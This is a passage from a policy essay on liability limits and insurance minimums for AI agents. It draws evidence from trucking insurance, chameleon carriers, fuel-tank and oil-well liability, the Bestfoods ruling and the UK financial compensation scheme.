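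The amount of harm above the limit, however, matters more for incentives than the number of crashes. The Trucking Alliance, a coalition of freight companies that wants a higher minimum, examined 8,692 settlements its members made between 2005 and 2011. If each member had carried only $750,000 of insurance, 42 percent of the settlement money would have been above the limit. The share for the whole industry may be lower, because companies that can afford large settlements probably attract larger claims.

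The American Trucking Associations' own figures also suggest that rare crashes matter a lot. Of all claims, 0.73 percent exceed $1 million and 0.31 percent exceed $2 million, so the part of losses between $1 million and $2 million averages between $3,100 and $7,300 across all claims. That is large next to an average crash cost of $18,000, although the samples differ.

Claims also understate the harm when the defendant has little money. Hymel and colleagues explain that when losses clearly exceed the policy, insurers often offer the victims the full limit to divide among themselves. If the carrier has no other assets, the victims gain little by suing for more. In one of their cases, a truck driver distracted by the radio killed two people and severely injured another. The claims came to $8.4 million, but the carrier had $1 million of insurance. The carrier agreed to pay $1.235 million over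 time to settle the largest claim.

The gap looks much bigger if one counts all of society's losses. The average fatal truck crash in 2005 cost $3.6 million, including a value for the lives lost and the cost of traffic delays. If trucks were at fault in 30 percent of that year's 4,551 fatal truck crashes, as Hymel and colleagues assume, they caused about 1,365. Nearly all of these would have cost more than $750,000, because federal safety calculations value a single life at several times that amount. A higher limit would close only part of the gap, because some of the trucks belonged to carriers not subject to the $750,000 rule and courts rarely award the full value that regulators put on a life.

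### Do carriers with less to lose crash more?

If having little to lose makes carriers careless, small carriers should have more crashes per vehicle than large ones, which usually have more assets and buy more insurance. Hymel and colleagues used federal records to compare crashes with fleet size for about 288,000 carriers.

| Vehicles in the fleet | Number of carriers | Crashes per 100 vehicles |
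|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138,750 | 5.56 |
| 2–5 | 97,042 | 5.53 |
| 6–15 | 31,700 | 5.76 |
| 16–50 | 14,435 | 5.73 |
| 51–500 | 5,573 | 5.14 |
| More than 500 | 477 | 3.68 |

The largest fleets had about a third fewer crashes per vehicle than one-truck companies, and their vehicles do not appear to have traveled less, based on the available mileage data. Hymel and colleagues also cite studies that link a carrier's net worth to its safety.

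But carriers with 6 to 50 vehicles had a slightly worse record than the smallest companies, which probably have the least money. One likely reason is that owners who drive their own truck risk being hurt in a crash. OOIDA also told the researchers that most of an owner-driver's savings are invested in the truck. Both give the driver a reason to be careful, however little insurance the law requires.

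Hymel and colleagues calculate that there would have been 23 percent fewer crashes if smaller carriers had matched the largest ones, and suggest that insurers could have achieved this by giving small and large carriers equal attention. This is surely too optimistic, because it attributes the whole difference to insurers. Large carriers also run more extensive safety programs and, as the researchers acknowledge, get more attention from federal inspectors.

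The researchers make a stronger case that insurers have little reason to look closely at small carriers. Insuring one truck for $1 million cost an average of $4,600 in 2010, less than the $5,302 it cost in 1985 even before adjusting for inflation. Inspecting a small carrier probably costs more than the premium, so an insurer may do better to wait for a violation or crash and then drop the carrier. Many insurers also have too few trucking customers to specialize. Of the 731 that covered trucks and buses in 2011, 557 had fewer than 50 such customers.

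FreightWaves' *Raising the trucking insurance minimum is overdue* cites newer research finding that the carriers with the worst safety profiles get the least scrutiny from insurers. Light scrutiny may make carriers less safe, but it may also be that insurers that inspect carefully refuse to cover dangerous carriers, leaving them to insurers that inspect less.

Specialist insurers may do better. OOIDA, which provides insurance to its members, says it screens them thoroughly. For an owner-driver with a very good record, it quoted Hymel and colleagues annual prices per truck of $5,050 for $750,000 of cover, $5,550 for $1 million and $6,600 for $2 million. Raising the minimum to $2 million would have increased this driver's premium by 31 percent. Since insurance is around 4 to 6 percent of a carrier's operating costs, those costs would have risen by less than 2 percent.

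Insurers also have useful information about which small carriers are dangerous. Hymel and colleagues took carriers with one to five vehicles that were active at the end of 2007, grouped them by their federal safety indicators, and counted their crashes over the next two years. Among carriers with at least two safety alerts, 15.9 percent had a crash that injured or killed someone, compared with 9.5 percent of those with one alert and 3.4 percent of those with no safety scores. Some of this difference may reflect mileage, because trucks that are driven more have more chances both to be inspected and to crash. But an insurer can use an alert to set a premium without knowing exactly why it predicts crashes.

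No published study appears to isolate the effect of the $750,000 minimum on how much care carriers take. The rule applied nationwide soon after deregulation transformed the industry, so researchers have no similar group of carriers without it. Carriers that need $5 million of cover are a poor comparison because they haul dangerous materials and tend to be much larger. Most carriers hold more than the minimum, partly because lenders expect $1 million. In the American Trucking Associations' data, 6.5 percent of policies for heavy trucks had limits below $1 million.

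Trucking became much safer while inflation eroded the real value of the insurance minimum. Between 1980 and 2009, deaths in crashes involving trucks fell by 44 percent, although tractor-trailer mileage rose by 180 percent. The shrinking minimum may still have made some carriers less careful, and safer vehicles, better roads and stronger enforcement could have hidden the effect.

### Closing a company to escape its record

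Higher premiums should make dangerous carriers improve or leave. According to FMCSA, Laharish Guntuka and colleagues found in 2019 that carriers with higher crash rates were more likely to leave the industry. But an owner can close a company with a bad record, register a new one and put the same trucks back on the road. People in the industry call the new company a chameleon or reincarnated carrier.

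A dangerous carrier that reopens under a new name can look like a new company. Insurers consider a carrier's accidents, its federal safety record and how long it has operated under its current name. If an insurer doesn't notice the connection to the old company, the owner avoids the higher premium that was supposed to encourage care. Closing the company can also leave victims with nobody to collect from. In one court case that Hymel and colleagues describe, an owner fraudulently transferred the company's assets and the family home to his wife, who then opened three chameleon carriers with the old company's trucks.

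The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tried to find out how common this was. Its report *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) looked for new applicants whose registration details matched those of an existing or former carrier. It counted a match only if the earlier carrier had a motive to hide, such as a history of safety violations. It found 759 such applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. *Heavy Duty Trucking* reported that about 66,000 carriers apply each year, so the 2010 figure is less than 2 percent of applicants.

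GAO found that 18 percent of applicants with chameleon attributes were involved in severe crashes, compared with 6 percent of other new applicants. GAO selected the first group partly for their links to carriers with something to hide, and their owners may simply have kept operating as badly as before, so the comparison does not show that changing names makes a carrier less careful. Some of the matches may also have been innocent, since GAO did not investigate each one. Even so, the difference is large enough to matter to an insurer that treats all new carriers alike.

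Carriers can change their names in response to even a small penalty. In 2009 GAO identified 20 bus companies that had probably reopened after regulators ordered them to stop operating. One had failed to pay a fine of about $5,000 for 11 safety violations. Investigators found its apparent successor in a shop in California, with the old company's brochures and business cards on the counter. Regulators later ordered the new company to stop operating too, again because of an unpaid fine.

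At the time of the 2012 study, FMCSA screened only bus companies and household movers, which made up 2 percent of new applicants, for signs of an earlier identity. GAO reports that the agency then adopted a matching method much like GAO's and extended the screening to all new carriers in February 2016. GAO had also found problems besides detection. Fines were low, the agency could not stop carriers from getting several registration numbers, and it was unclear whether state or federal law determined when two companies were the same.

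Carriers still close and reopen. *DOT watchdog refers 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in 6 months* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported in November that the watchdog's targets included reincarnated carriers, falsified inspection records and fraudulent registrations. Two bills from 2026, the SAFE Act and the REVOKE Act, take different approaches to catching repeat offenders (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Catching chameleons*). The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary deactivate certain registration numbers immediately (FleetOwner, 2026, *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*).

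### Suing the broker that chose the carrier

When a carrier cannot pay, its victims have reason to look for a richer defendant, such as the freight broker, which finds carriers for businesses with goods to ship. About 28,000 brokers arrange roughly a third of American freight. A broker keeps the difference between what the shipper pays and what the carrier charges, so it earns more by hiring a cheaper carrier. If carriers can cut their prices by neglecting safety, a broker that faces no liability has a financial reason to hire the ones that do.

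The Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026) settled whether federal law protects brokers from these lawsuits. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit the tractor-trailer he had stopped at the side of an Illinois road. The truck's driver worked for Caribe Transport II, a carrier hired for the job by the broker C.H. Robinson. Montgomery argued that C.H. Robinson should have known the carrier was unsafe because federal regulators had given it only a "conditional" rating, allegedly after finding problems with its drivers' qualifications and hours, its maintenance and its crash rate.

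The lower courts had dismissed the claim against C.H. Robinson under a 1994 law that prevents states from regulating the prices, routes and services of trucking companies. A 1995 amendment extended the law to brokers. The law exempts state safety rules about motor vehicles, and on May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this exemption covers claims that a broker carelessly hired an unsafe carrier. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether C.H. Robinson had been careless.

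The ruling gives brokers a reason to check carriers' safety. Federal rules require brokers to choose a registered carrier but otherwise set no safety standards for that choice, as Justice Kavanaugh noted in a separate opinion that Justice Alito joined. A broker that ignores a bad rating may now have to pay for the resulting crash, so dangerous carriers could lose business even if their own insurers never inspect them. Negligence works well for this kind of precaution because courts can see fairly easily whether a broker looked up a public rating.

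But a broker is liable only for its own negligence. Kavanaugh expected brokers that act reasonably and hire reputable carriers to win these cases, though he acknowledged that litigation and insurance would still cost them money. If a carrier with a good record causes a $5 million injury, the victim may still collect only from the carrier and its insurance. A broker could also check a chameleon carrier's record, find nothing wrong and hire it without being negligent. Brokers might respond by avoiding new carriers, which would exclude some chameleons but also hurt honest newcomers.

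Some brokers may not be able to pay either. The law requires each to post $75,000 of financial security, but this covers unpaid freight charges, not crashes. Kavanaugh took the lack of compulsory crash insurance as some evidence that Congress had not expected such lawsuits, although he found the arguments on the other side stronger. He also pointed out that brokers could ask Congress to change the law. The law firm Steptoe & Johnson examines that possibility in *Is Congress the Next Stop for Freight Brokers*.

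### From trucks to agents

The history of the $750,000 minimum shows that a fixed dollar amount can stay in place for decades if regulators lack the evidence to justify a new one. The same could happen under the Delaware bill, which would let an official set the minimum capital amount but specifies no formula. Indexing would prevent inflation from eroding the minimum, but an agent may be able to do more damage after each upgrade, so a suitable minimum might have to rise much faster than prices. Legislators could avoid FMCSA's difficulty by requiring insurers to report claims from the start.

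Chameleon carriers, which close and reopen under new names, are an even closer parallel. A trucker who changes names still needs trucks, drivers and somewhere to park, and any of these can reveal the link to the old company. Someone who closes one thinly funded company and moves its AI agent to another may only need to copy some files. Registering the human owner, as Arbel and colleagues propose for A-corps, would help, but trucking companies register too, and some owners hide behind relatives. Recording accidents by model and developer, as well as by company, would make it harder to escape the record by changing the company's name.

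The lesson from broker liability applies most directly to a business that chooses an agent or a marketplace that recommends one. A duty to choose carefully could steer customers toward safer agents, but only if they could consult something like federal trucking safety ratings. The duty would put less direct pressure on the developer, whose role is more like designing the truck and training its driver.

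Trucking's improving safety record offers little reassurance about agents with small pools. Truck drivers have their own lives at stake, police and inspectors can stop them on the road, and insurers can learn from about half a million truck crashes a year. A developer's staff are rarely in physical danger when an agent deletes a database, and outsiders have far fewer chances to see how the agent works beforehand. Truck crashes are also mostly separate events, because one tired driver's mistake does not mean that thousands of others make it the same afternoon.

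## Fuel tanks, oil wells and polluting subsidiaries: evidence from environmental liability

Environmental law offers better comparisons than trucking does, because states and courts have often changed who pays for pollution in one jurisdiction while neighboring ones kept the old rule.

A new liability rule can reduce harm by making firms more careful, or by driving out the riskiest firms so that safer ones take over their business. Accidents can fall in either case, so we can't tell from accident counts alone which effect occurred. The difference matters for AI agents because a rule that works mainly by driving out risky firms achieves little if their owners can open new ones, as chameleon carriers do.

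### A flat fee and a risk-based premium for the same kind of tank

Gas stations store fuel in underground tanks, and bare steel tanks corrode. In the early to mid-1990s, a small leak typically cost between $60,000 and $100,000 to clean up. An unrepaired leak keeps growing and can reach drinking water. Many stations are small businesses, and a bad leak can easily cost more than the station's future profits. Their owners are much like a developer whose pool is too small to cover the accident its agent might cause.

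Federal rules issued in 1988 require tank owners to show that they can pay at least $1 million for each leak. An owner can buy private insurance or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each created a fund in 1988 or 1989. Owners paid a small fee, which in funds of this kind was typically $100 a year per tank, and a tax on fuel covered most of the cost. The fee was the same for a new fiberglass tank and a rusting steel one. State funds were supposed to require owners to meet technical standards, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that administrators did not always withhold money from those who fell short, because paying for cleanups was "a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice".

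By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to turn to private insurers. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) used this difference and records on about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in the three states between 1990 and 2003. Their study is the closest real test of a pool with flat premiums against one with risk-based premiums.

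Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. On one large insurer's 2004 price list, $1 million of cover cost as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A station owner with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks would have saved about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year sooner, but nothing in Illinois. Paying for the work a year early would have cost roughly $2,700.

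Past leaks affected the premium much less than the equipment did. The same insurer added 10 to 20 percent after a leak, which for those three old tanks comes to at most about $830 a year. Most of the incentive therefore came from pricing the features that predict leaks. This kind of pricing suits rare accidents because it gives the owner a reason to act before anything goes wrong.

| Leaks per 100 sites per year | Michigan | Illinois | Indiana |
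|---|---|---|---|
| All sites, 1990–94 | 6.51 | 5.23 | 3.62 |
| All sites, 1996–2003 | 2.56 | 2.82 | 1.84 |
| Sites in use throughout, 1990–94 | 8.08 | 6.27 | 6.04 |
| Sites in use throughout, 1996–2003 | 3.51 | 3.72 | 3.84 |

Michigan's overall leak rate fell by 3.95 per 100 sites and Illinois's by 2.42. The difference of 1.53 is 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years, it amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks, which would have cost around $400 million to clean up.

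That estimate assumes that, without the switch, Michigan would have had the same drop in leaks per 100 sites as Illinois. But Michigan started with a higher rate, so it might instead have had the same percentage drop as Illinois, 46 percent. On that assumption the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect but much smaller than the published figure.

Illinois's own leak rate nearly halved while owners went on paying a flat fee. Many old stations closed in those years, and federal rules required every tank to have leak detection by the end of 1993 and protection against corrosion by the end of 1998. Direct regulation can therefore achieve much of the reduction in leaks when officials know what makes a tank safe, but they have no comparably settled list of precautions for an AI agent.

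### Better tanks or fewer bad stations?

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from greater care, and the other half came from the closure of leakier stations. Stations closed at about the same rate in both states. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites still in use fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois. But the stations that closed in Michigan had leaked more than those that closed in Illinois.

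The other half came from sites that stayed in use throughout. Their leak rate fell by 4.57 per 100 sites in Michigan and 2.55 in Illinois. Michigan owners cut the number of tanks they used by 16 percent. The average number of tanks per site that were more than 20 years old stayed level in Michigan but rose by 31 percent in Illinois. Nobody systematically recorded how often owners tested their tanks or repaired their equipment, so the evidence for better maintenance is indirect.

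The main weakness is that only one state switched. Michigan had the oldest tanks and the highest leak rate at the start, so it had the most room to improve. Tank owners there may also have hurried to report old leaks before the fund closed, which would exaggerate the later fall. Yin and colleagues left out 1995, the year of the switch, and found that no single year explains the result.

Private insurance might also have led owners to hide leaks, since reporting one raises the premium. The researchers doubt this happened much, because the penalty for failing to report a leak was $11,000 a day, an insurer could cancel the policy, and buyers normally test the ground before they purchase a station. Nine more states had closed their funds to new claims by 2007, and the researchers wanted the study repeated there.

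The result is also harder to apply to AI agents because Michigan's owners moved from a flat fee that covered a small part of the cost to premiums that were both higher and risk-based. A high flat premium might have had some effect too, but it would probably have pushed more stations to close, and Michigan's closure rate was no higher than its neighbors'. It would also have given owners no reason to replace old tanks early. The link between price and risk is therefore the most likely explanation.

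Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) find in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines after a leak do too little because small firms can escape them through bankruptcy. Mandating precautions and fining firms that don't take them also falls short, because small firms ignore the mandates. Insurance can succeed because the owner pays for the risk in advance.

Fuel tanks also show that insurers can price small policies by risk, although Trout expects such policies to get standard terms. Tank insurers did so on policies worth a few hundred or a few thousand dollars a year because they could tell so much about a tank from its age, material and number of walls. Insurers might similarly price an agent's policy by where its backups are stored and whether it needs approval to delete data, but the quality of a developer's testing is much harder to record on a form. Station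 owners also chose the tanks they insured, whereas a deployer who insures an agent usually has no say in how the developer trained it.

### Texas drillers that could no longer rely on bankruptcy

An oil company has to plug its wells when they stop producing, and it may also have to pay for spills and polluted groundwater. A company with few assets can pump a well until it no longer makes money, then go bankrupt and leave the cleanup to the state. In 2001 a Texas law required drillers to buy private insurance for damages beyond what their own assets could cover. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on a company's safety record and its ability to pay environmental costs, so a poor company with a bad record would pay the most.

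Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used Texas's administrative records to study how small and large drillers responded. Small companies changed the most, as would be expected if they had been counting on bankruptcy. They produced less oil and gas, and their environmental results improved substantially. Most of the production they gave up went to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks this production may have cost society more than it was worth.

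The drop in production matches the prediction that a low limit on liability leads to too much risky activity as well as too little care.

The Texas findings are stronger evidence about which companies should be drilling than about how carefully a given company drills. A company that pumps less oil will tend to pollute less even if it is no more careful than before. If the worst small companies quit, the average for small companies would improve even if none of the others changed their methods. The comparison is also valid only if nothing else affected small drillers in particular at the time.

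The law also did not end unpaid cleanups. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil in Texas, collects bonds from companies before they begin to operate. A bond is money or a guarantee that the state can use if a company leaves without cleaning up. The size of the bond depends on how many wells a company has, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. Two companies with the same number of wells can therefore post the same bond even if one company's wells would cost much more to plug. In one year of the pandemic, 31 oil companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas, and many wells no longer had an owner able to plug them. Virginia Palacios, who runs the watchdog group Commission Shift, said taxpayers would have to pay.

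A bond smaller than the cost of cleanup leaves part of the harm uncovered, as does a $2 million policy on an agent that can do $10 million of damage. Delaware's minimum capital amount could also fall short if officials set it by the number of agents a company runs and ignored what those agents can do.

The risk can also pass to new owners over time. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes Remnant, a company that came to aging oil fields in New Mexico in 2015 and briefly raised production. Within four years it had filed for bankruptcy protection, and its leaders had moved assets and liabilities between companies they managed. It left 401 wells, a few still pumping and more idle. An old AI agent could follow a similar path if it still earned a little money but not enough to justify the cost of maintaining it. A well-funded owner would want to get rid of it,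 and the most likely buyer would be someone with few assets to lose.

### What subsidiaries did when their parents gained protection

Michigan and Texas both made polluters bear more of the risk. A 1998 Supreme Court ruling instead let many parent companies bear less, and it provides the most direct evidence on how a stronger liability shield affects the care companies take.

The Superfund law of 1980, known as CERCLA, lets the EPA clean up toxic sites and charge the companies responsible, even after a site has closed. Cleaning up a site on the EPA's priority list costs $43 million on average, which can be far more than the polluter can pay. In three of the largest cases, each with a claim of more than $2 billion, the company went bankrupt and the EPA recovered only a fraction of its claim.

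If the polluter is a subsidiary, the EPA may want its parent company to pay. CERCLA makes a site's "owners or operators" liable, but Congress did not define when a parent counts as an operator. Some federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it had the power to control the subsidiary, and others if it actually exercised control. The rest held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud.

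In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the two broader tests. A parent now has to pay only if it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting facility itself. Ordinary supervision, such as choosing a subsidiary's directors or approving its budget, is not enough. The ruling strengthened parents' protection from liability in states where the broader tests had applied and made much less difference elsewhere.

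In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared plants in the two groups of states from 1994 to 2003. Their sample covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared each plant with others owned by the same parent and with others using the same chemicals, so a parent's financial troubles or a new rule for one chemical should not explain the result.

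In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to the other plants. Their output and employment did not measurably increase, so they were releasing more waste for the same output. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes. Their use of cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping, did not change.

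The increase came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries. The theory predicts this because a liability shield makes no difference to a parent whose subsidiary can pay for the whole cleanup. The effect was also stronger where the parent was close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities, perhaps because such companies needed cash immediately and a future cleanup was less urgent. Investors seem to have valued the protection, since shares in the parents with the most to gain earned abnormal returns of about 1 percent around the time the Supreme Court heard arguments in the case.

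Akey and Appel followed the same plants before and after, and found no reliable increase in the number of subsidiaries going out of business. Output and employment also barely moved, so the extra pollution does not come from dirty firms replacing clean ones. Their study therefore isolates the effect on care better than the work on tanks or oil wells.

Its measure of care is crude, however. Plants report whether they took a step to reduce a chemical, but the EPA data do not show how much the step cost or achieved. Plants reported equipment and process changes for only about 5 percent of chemicals in a given year, so a 15 to 17 percent drop is less than one percentage point. Ground releases were zero for nearly 85 percent of the chemicals reported, so a minority of plants account for the increase. Pounds released are also an imperfect measure of harm, because waste in a landfill may never hurt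 anyone.

Before the ruling, plants in states with broader parent liability had already taken more steps to reduce pollution than the other plants had. This fits the idea that liability had made them careful, but it also makes the two groups harder to compare. The EPA may also have stopped pursuing some nearly insolvent subsidiaries because it could no longer expect their parents to pay, in which case weaker enforcement might explain part of the increase.

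An increase of 5 to 9 percent is small compared with the running example, in which a $2 million pool made accidents five times as likely. But *Bestfoods* gave parent companies only some additional protection from liability. They had not been certain to pay before the ruling, some still had to pay afterwards, and another federal law continued to regulate waste at working plants. Complete protection for AI developers, with little safety regulation, could have a larger effect. The study is good evidence of the direction of the change, but much weaker evidence of its size for AI agents.

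The distinction between supervising a plant and running it could also discourage care. A parent that sends its own experts to manage a subsidiary's waste risks becoming liable, while one that only approves the budget does not. The Delaware draft sensibly preserves a member's liability for its own conduct, but this could create a similar problem. A developer might keep its engineers away from an agent's daily operation, even if they are best able to notice problems.

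### Giving the dangerous work to a smaller firm

A company that wants to avoid liability can also pay a poorer one to do the dangerous work. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Life Sciences was to buy its raw materials from Allied and sell the Kepone back to it. Pesticide dust covered the factory floor, and both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River in Virginia. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32, and it never paid. Alberini and Austin (1999) describe this case in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* and then try to find out how common such arrangements are.

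*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) is the best-known earlier study. It concerns dangers such as workplace carcinogens, which may not make anyone ill for decades. This delay gives a company time to move its assets or close before the claims arrive. Ringleb and Wiggins examined the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980, spanning important changes in liability rules in the early 1970s. Industries that exposed workers to more proven or suspected carcinogens attracted more small firms after liability rose. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that large companies were getting rid of their most hazardous work.

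Small firms could have entered those industries without any large company handing over work. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) shows that a small firm can have lower costs simply because it will never pay for its worst accidents, which lets it undercut a large competitor and take its customers. Higher liability may also change prices in ways that attract new firms, whether or not they could pay a claim. A rise in the number of small firms is therefore weak evidence that large ones are divesting.

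Stronger evidence comes from how companies organized production. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found that firms facing claims over hazardous materials were more likely to leave stages of production to other companies. Van 't Veld and colleagues think this supports the original explanation and offer theirs as an addition. In both explanations, dangerous work moves to firms with less to lose. But neither the number of small firms nor the way production is divided among companies shows how careful those firms are.

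Alberini and Austin addressed that question more directly by studying injuries from chemical spills in American states between 1987 and 1995. Some states made polluters strictly liable for cleanups under their own versions of Superfund, while others required proof of negligence. In a simple comparison, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it. Taken at face value, this would mean that strict liability made chemical firms much more dangerous.

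More likely, states with bad records adopted strict liability because of those records. Past spills and injuries were good predictors of which states would adopt it. When the researchers allowed for this, the result reversed, and a state with strict liability had about half as many injuries as a comparable state without it. Among states with strict liability, injuries fell slowly, by roughly 10 percent every five years.

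They then looked at small and large manufacturing plants separately. In states with strict liability, a 1 percent increase in the number of plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with a 1.24 percent increase in injuries, and the number of larger plants made no difference. In states with negligence rules, injuries rose with the number of larger plants instead. One would expect this pattern if strict liability pushed risky processes into small companies that could not pay for accidents.

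This evidence falls well short of proof. The researchers had no data on firms' assets, so they used the number of employees at a plant instead, but a plant with 15 workers may belong to a very rich company. They also had no data on insurance or safety spending. Their statistical correction relies partly on past injuries to predict which states adopted strict liability, but past injuries may be related to later ones for other reasons. The results link small plants to injuries, but they do not show that any particular company outsourced its dangerous work, or that the number of small firms grew after a state changed its law.

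Oil shipping is a more visible example. When Congress was about to remove dollar limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, some shippers prepared to divide their fleets into companies that each owned a single tanker. Royal Dutch/Shell said it would reduce shipments to the United States in tankers it owned or managed. A Texas oil trader offered to own other companies' oil while it was at sea, and so take on the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Single-ship companies owned 29.6 percent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991, though much of the increase may have come before the law.

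Companies can also separate themselves from liability for harm they have already done. *Environmental Spinoffs* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) describes businesses that moved old environmental liabilities into new companies with too little money to meet them. A firm that expects to be able to do this later has less reason to be careful now, although the spinoff itself does not change the care it took in the past.

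Owners of a thinly funded firm have a similar reason to take out its profits as soon as they can. van ’t Veld and colleagues use this point to criticize Beard's finding that such firms may take too much care. They argue that self-interested owners would pay themselves a dividend instead of leaving spare money in the firm. The criticism applies well to an A-corp, whose human owners could do the same.

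Higher liability can favor large firms over small ones. This happens if doubling a firm's size at least halves its accident rate per unit of output for the same safety spending per unit, because the larger firm then has no more accidents in total and can spread their cost over more sales. AI developers may have this advantage, since a developer can test a model once and apply what it learns to every copy. Ordinarily that would help large, well-funded developers compete with small ones that cannot pay for accidents. But if the law lets a large developer put each agent in its own thinly funded company, the developer can keep the cost advantage of being large and still limit what victims collect.

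## Banks, insurers and financial advisers: evidence from pooled guarantees

Several designs for AI agents rely on a compensation fund that a whole industry pays into. Financial firms have run such funds for decades. When a bank, an insurer or a financial adviser fails, its surviving competitors often have to compensate its customers.

In the running example, a fund of this kind doesn't change the developer's incentive. A developer with a $2 million pool loses $2 million in a $10 million accident whether the victims or its competitors bear the other $8 million, so it spends $69,000 on care either way. The fund reduces care only if it replaces liability that the developer would otherwise face, or if it makes other people less watchful.

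In finance, the people who stand to lose money when a firm fails are its customers. Someone with money at risk in a bank has a reason to look for a safe one, and a guarantee removes most of that reason. Strangers harmed by an AI agent didn't choose it, so the evidence from finance applies best to businesses that pick an agent and lose money when it goes wrong.

### British advisers who pay for their competitors' mistakes

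Britain requires financial advisers to hold professional indemnity insurance, which pays when a client wins compensation for bad advice. These policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so they may pay nothing once an adviser has closed. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) then compensates the clients, and firms still in business pay for it through a levy.

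Between 2016 and 2022, the FSCS paid out nearly £760 million for poor advice from failed firms, and 75 of those firms accounted for 95 percent of it, an average of about £9.6 million each. These figures come from *Personal investment firms that give bad advice to hold capital for redress*, an announcement by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates advisers.

The FSCS's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) reports that the scheme paid £267 million in compensation in the year to March 2026, including more than £125 million for unsuitable investment and pension advice. It recovered £34.4 million from failed firms. Professional Adviser's *FSCS forecasts £360m levy for 2027/28* (2026) reports that the levy on the whole financial industry could rise from £247 million to £360 million in a year.

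An adviser's share of the levy depends on its income. In a worked example from the FCA's *Financial Services Compensation Scheme Levy Calculation Notes*, a firm with £340,000 of eligible income owes £2,014.90 for 2026/27 toward compensation and the cost of handling claims, or about £5.93 per £1,000 of income. A reckless firm with the same income would owe the same amount. If another adviser's failure added £10 million to this class of firms' bill, the firm in the example would pay about £270 of it.

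Banks' contributions toward compensation vary with their risk, measured by factors such as capital, leverage, liquidity and asset quality. An official inquiry, the Financial Advice Market Review, recommended a risk-based levy for advisers too, according to Professional Adviser's *FAMR*, but the 2026/27 formula still uses income. One difficulty may be that a bank's balance sheet shows much of its risk, while outsiders find the quality of pension advice as hard to judge as the quality of a developer's testing.

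Compulsory insurance has not filled the gap. *FCA says lack of proper PI cover places 'unfair' burden on FSCS* (King) describes a letter in which the regulator told firms that some advisers had inadequate cover and financial resources, and that it was unfair for other firms to bear the cost through the levy. Requiring more cover could push firms out of the market, and the Financial Advice Market Review wanted to know whether expensive insurance was already doing so.

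These figures show who pays for bad advice, but they don't show that the scheme caused any of it, because there is no comparable British market without the FSCS. An adviser that stays in business still has to answer complaints, renew its insurance and satisfy the regulator.

A levy can also rise suddenly for reasons unrelated to the firms that pay it. *Per broker CSLR special levy surges by over 2,600%* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reported in November that one broking business in Australia had received a bill of more than $800,000 from a similar scheme.

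### Closing a firm and keeping its clients

An advisory firm's most valuable asset is often its client bank, meaning its list of clients and the ongoing fees they pay. An owner who expects claims against the firm can move the client bank to another company and leave the claims with the old one.

The FCA's *Redress liabilities* describes six ways that firms and their owners avoid compensating clients. In the simplest, called phoenixing, a firm shuts down and a new one takes over its assets. In lifeboating, the firm moves its clients to a connected company while it is still open, then dissolves later without compensating anyone. Some owners use a manager with a clean record as a front. Others sell the client bank for less than it is worth, sometimes to a firm that they then join. Some restructure a group so that the claims and the assets end up in different companies. An owner may also sell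 at a fair price but not use the money to compensate clients.

These firms resemble trucking's chameleon carriers, and the levy rules give them a small extra advantage, because a newly authorized firm pays nothing toward compensation in its first year. But the regulator decides who may run an advice firm and can refuse people who have left claims unpaid, a power that would have helped in trucking. In the first ten months of 2020 it turned away 12 firms that it suspected of phoenixing, according to King's *FCA denies 12 advice firms authorisation following phoenixing suspicions*. That figure covers only the firms it caught, but the problem may not be widespread, since the FCA's *Expectations of firms selling client banks* refers to a small number of cases in which firms sold their clients despite owing compensation.

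In November 2023 the FCA proposed, in *Capital deduction for redress*, to make firms set money aside earlier. An adviser would estimate how much compensation it might owe and subtract that from the capital it counts toward its regulatory minimum. Suppose a firm has £150,000 of capital, must hold at least £80,000, and may owe clients £100,000. It could count only £50,000, so it would fall short, and a rule would automatically stop it from disposing of its assets. This would prevent an owner from taking the money out while clients were still discovering their losses.

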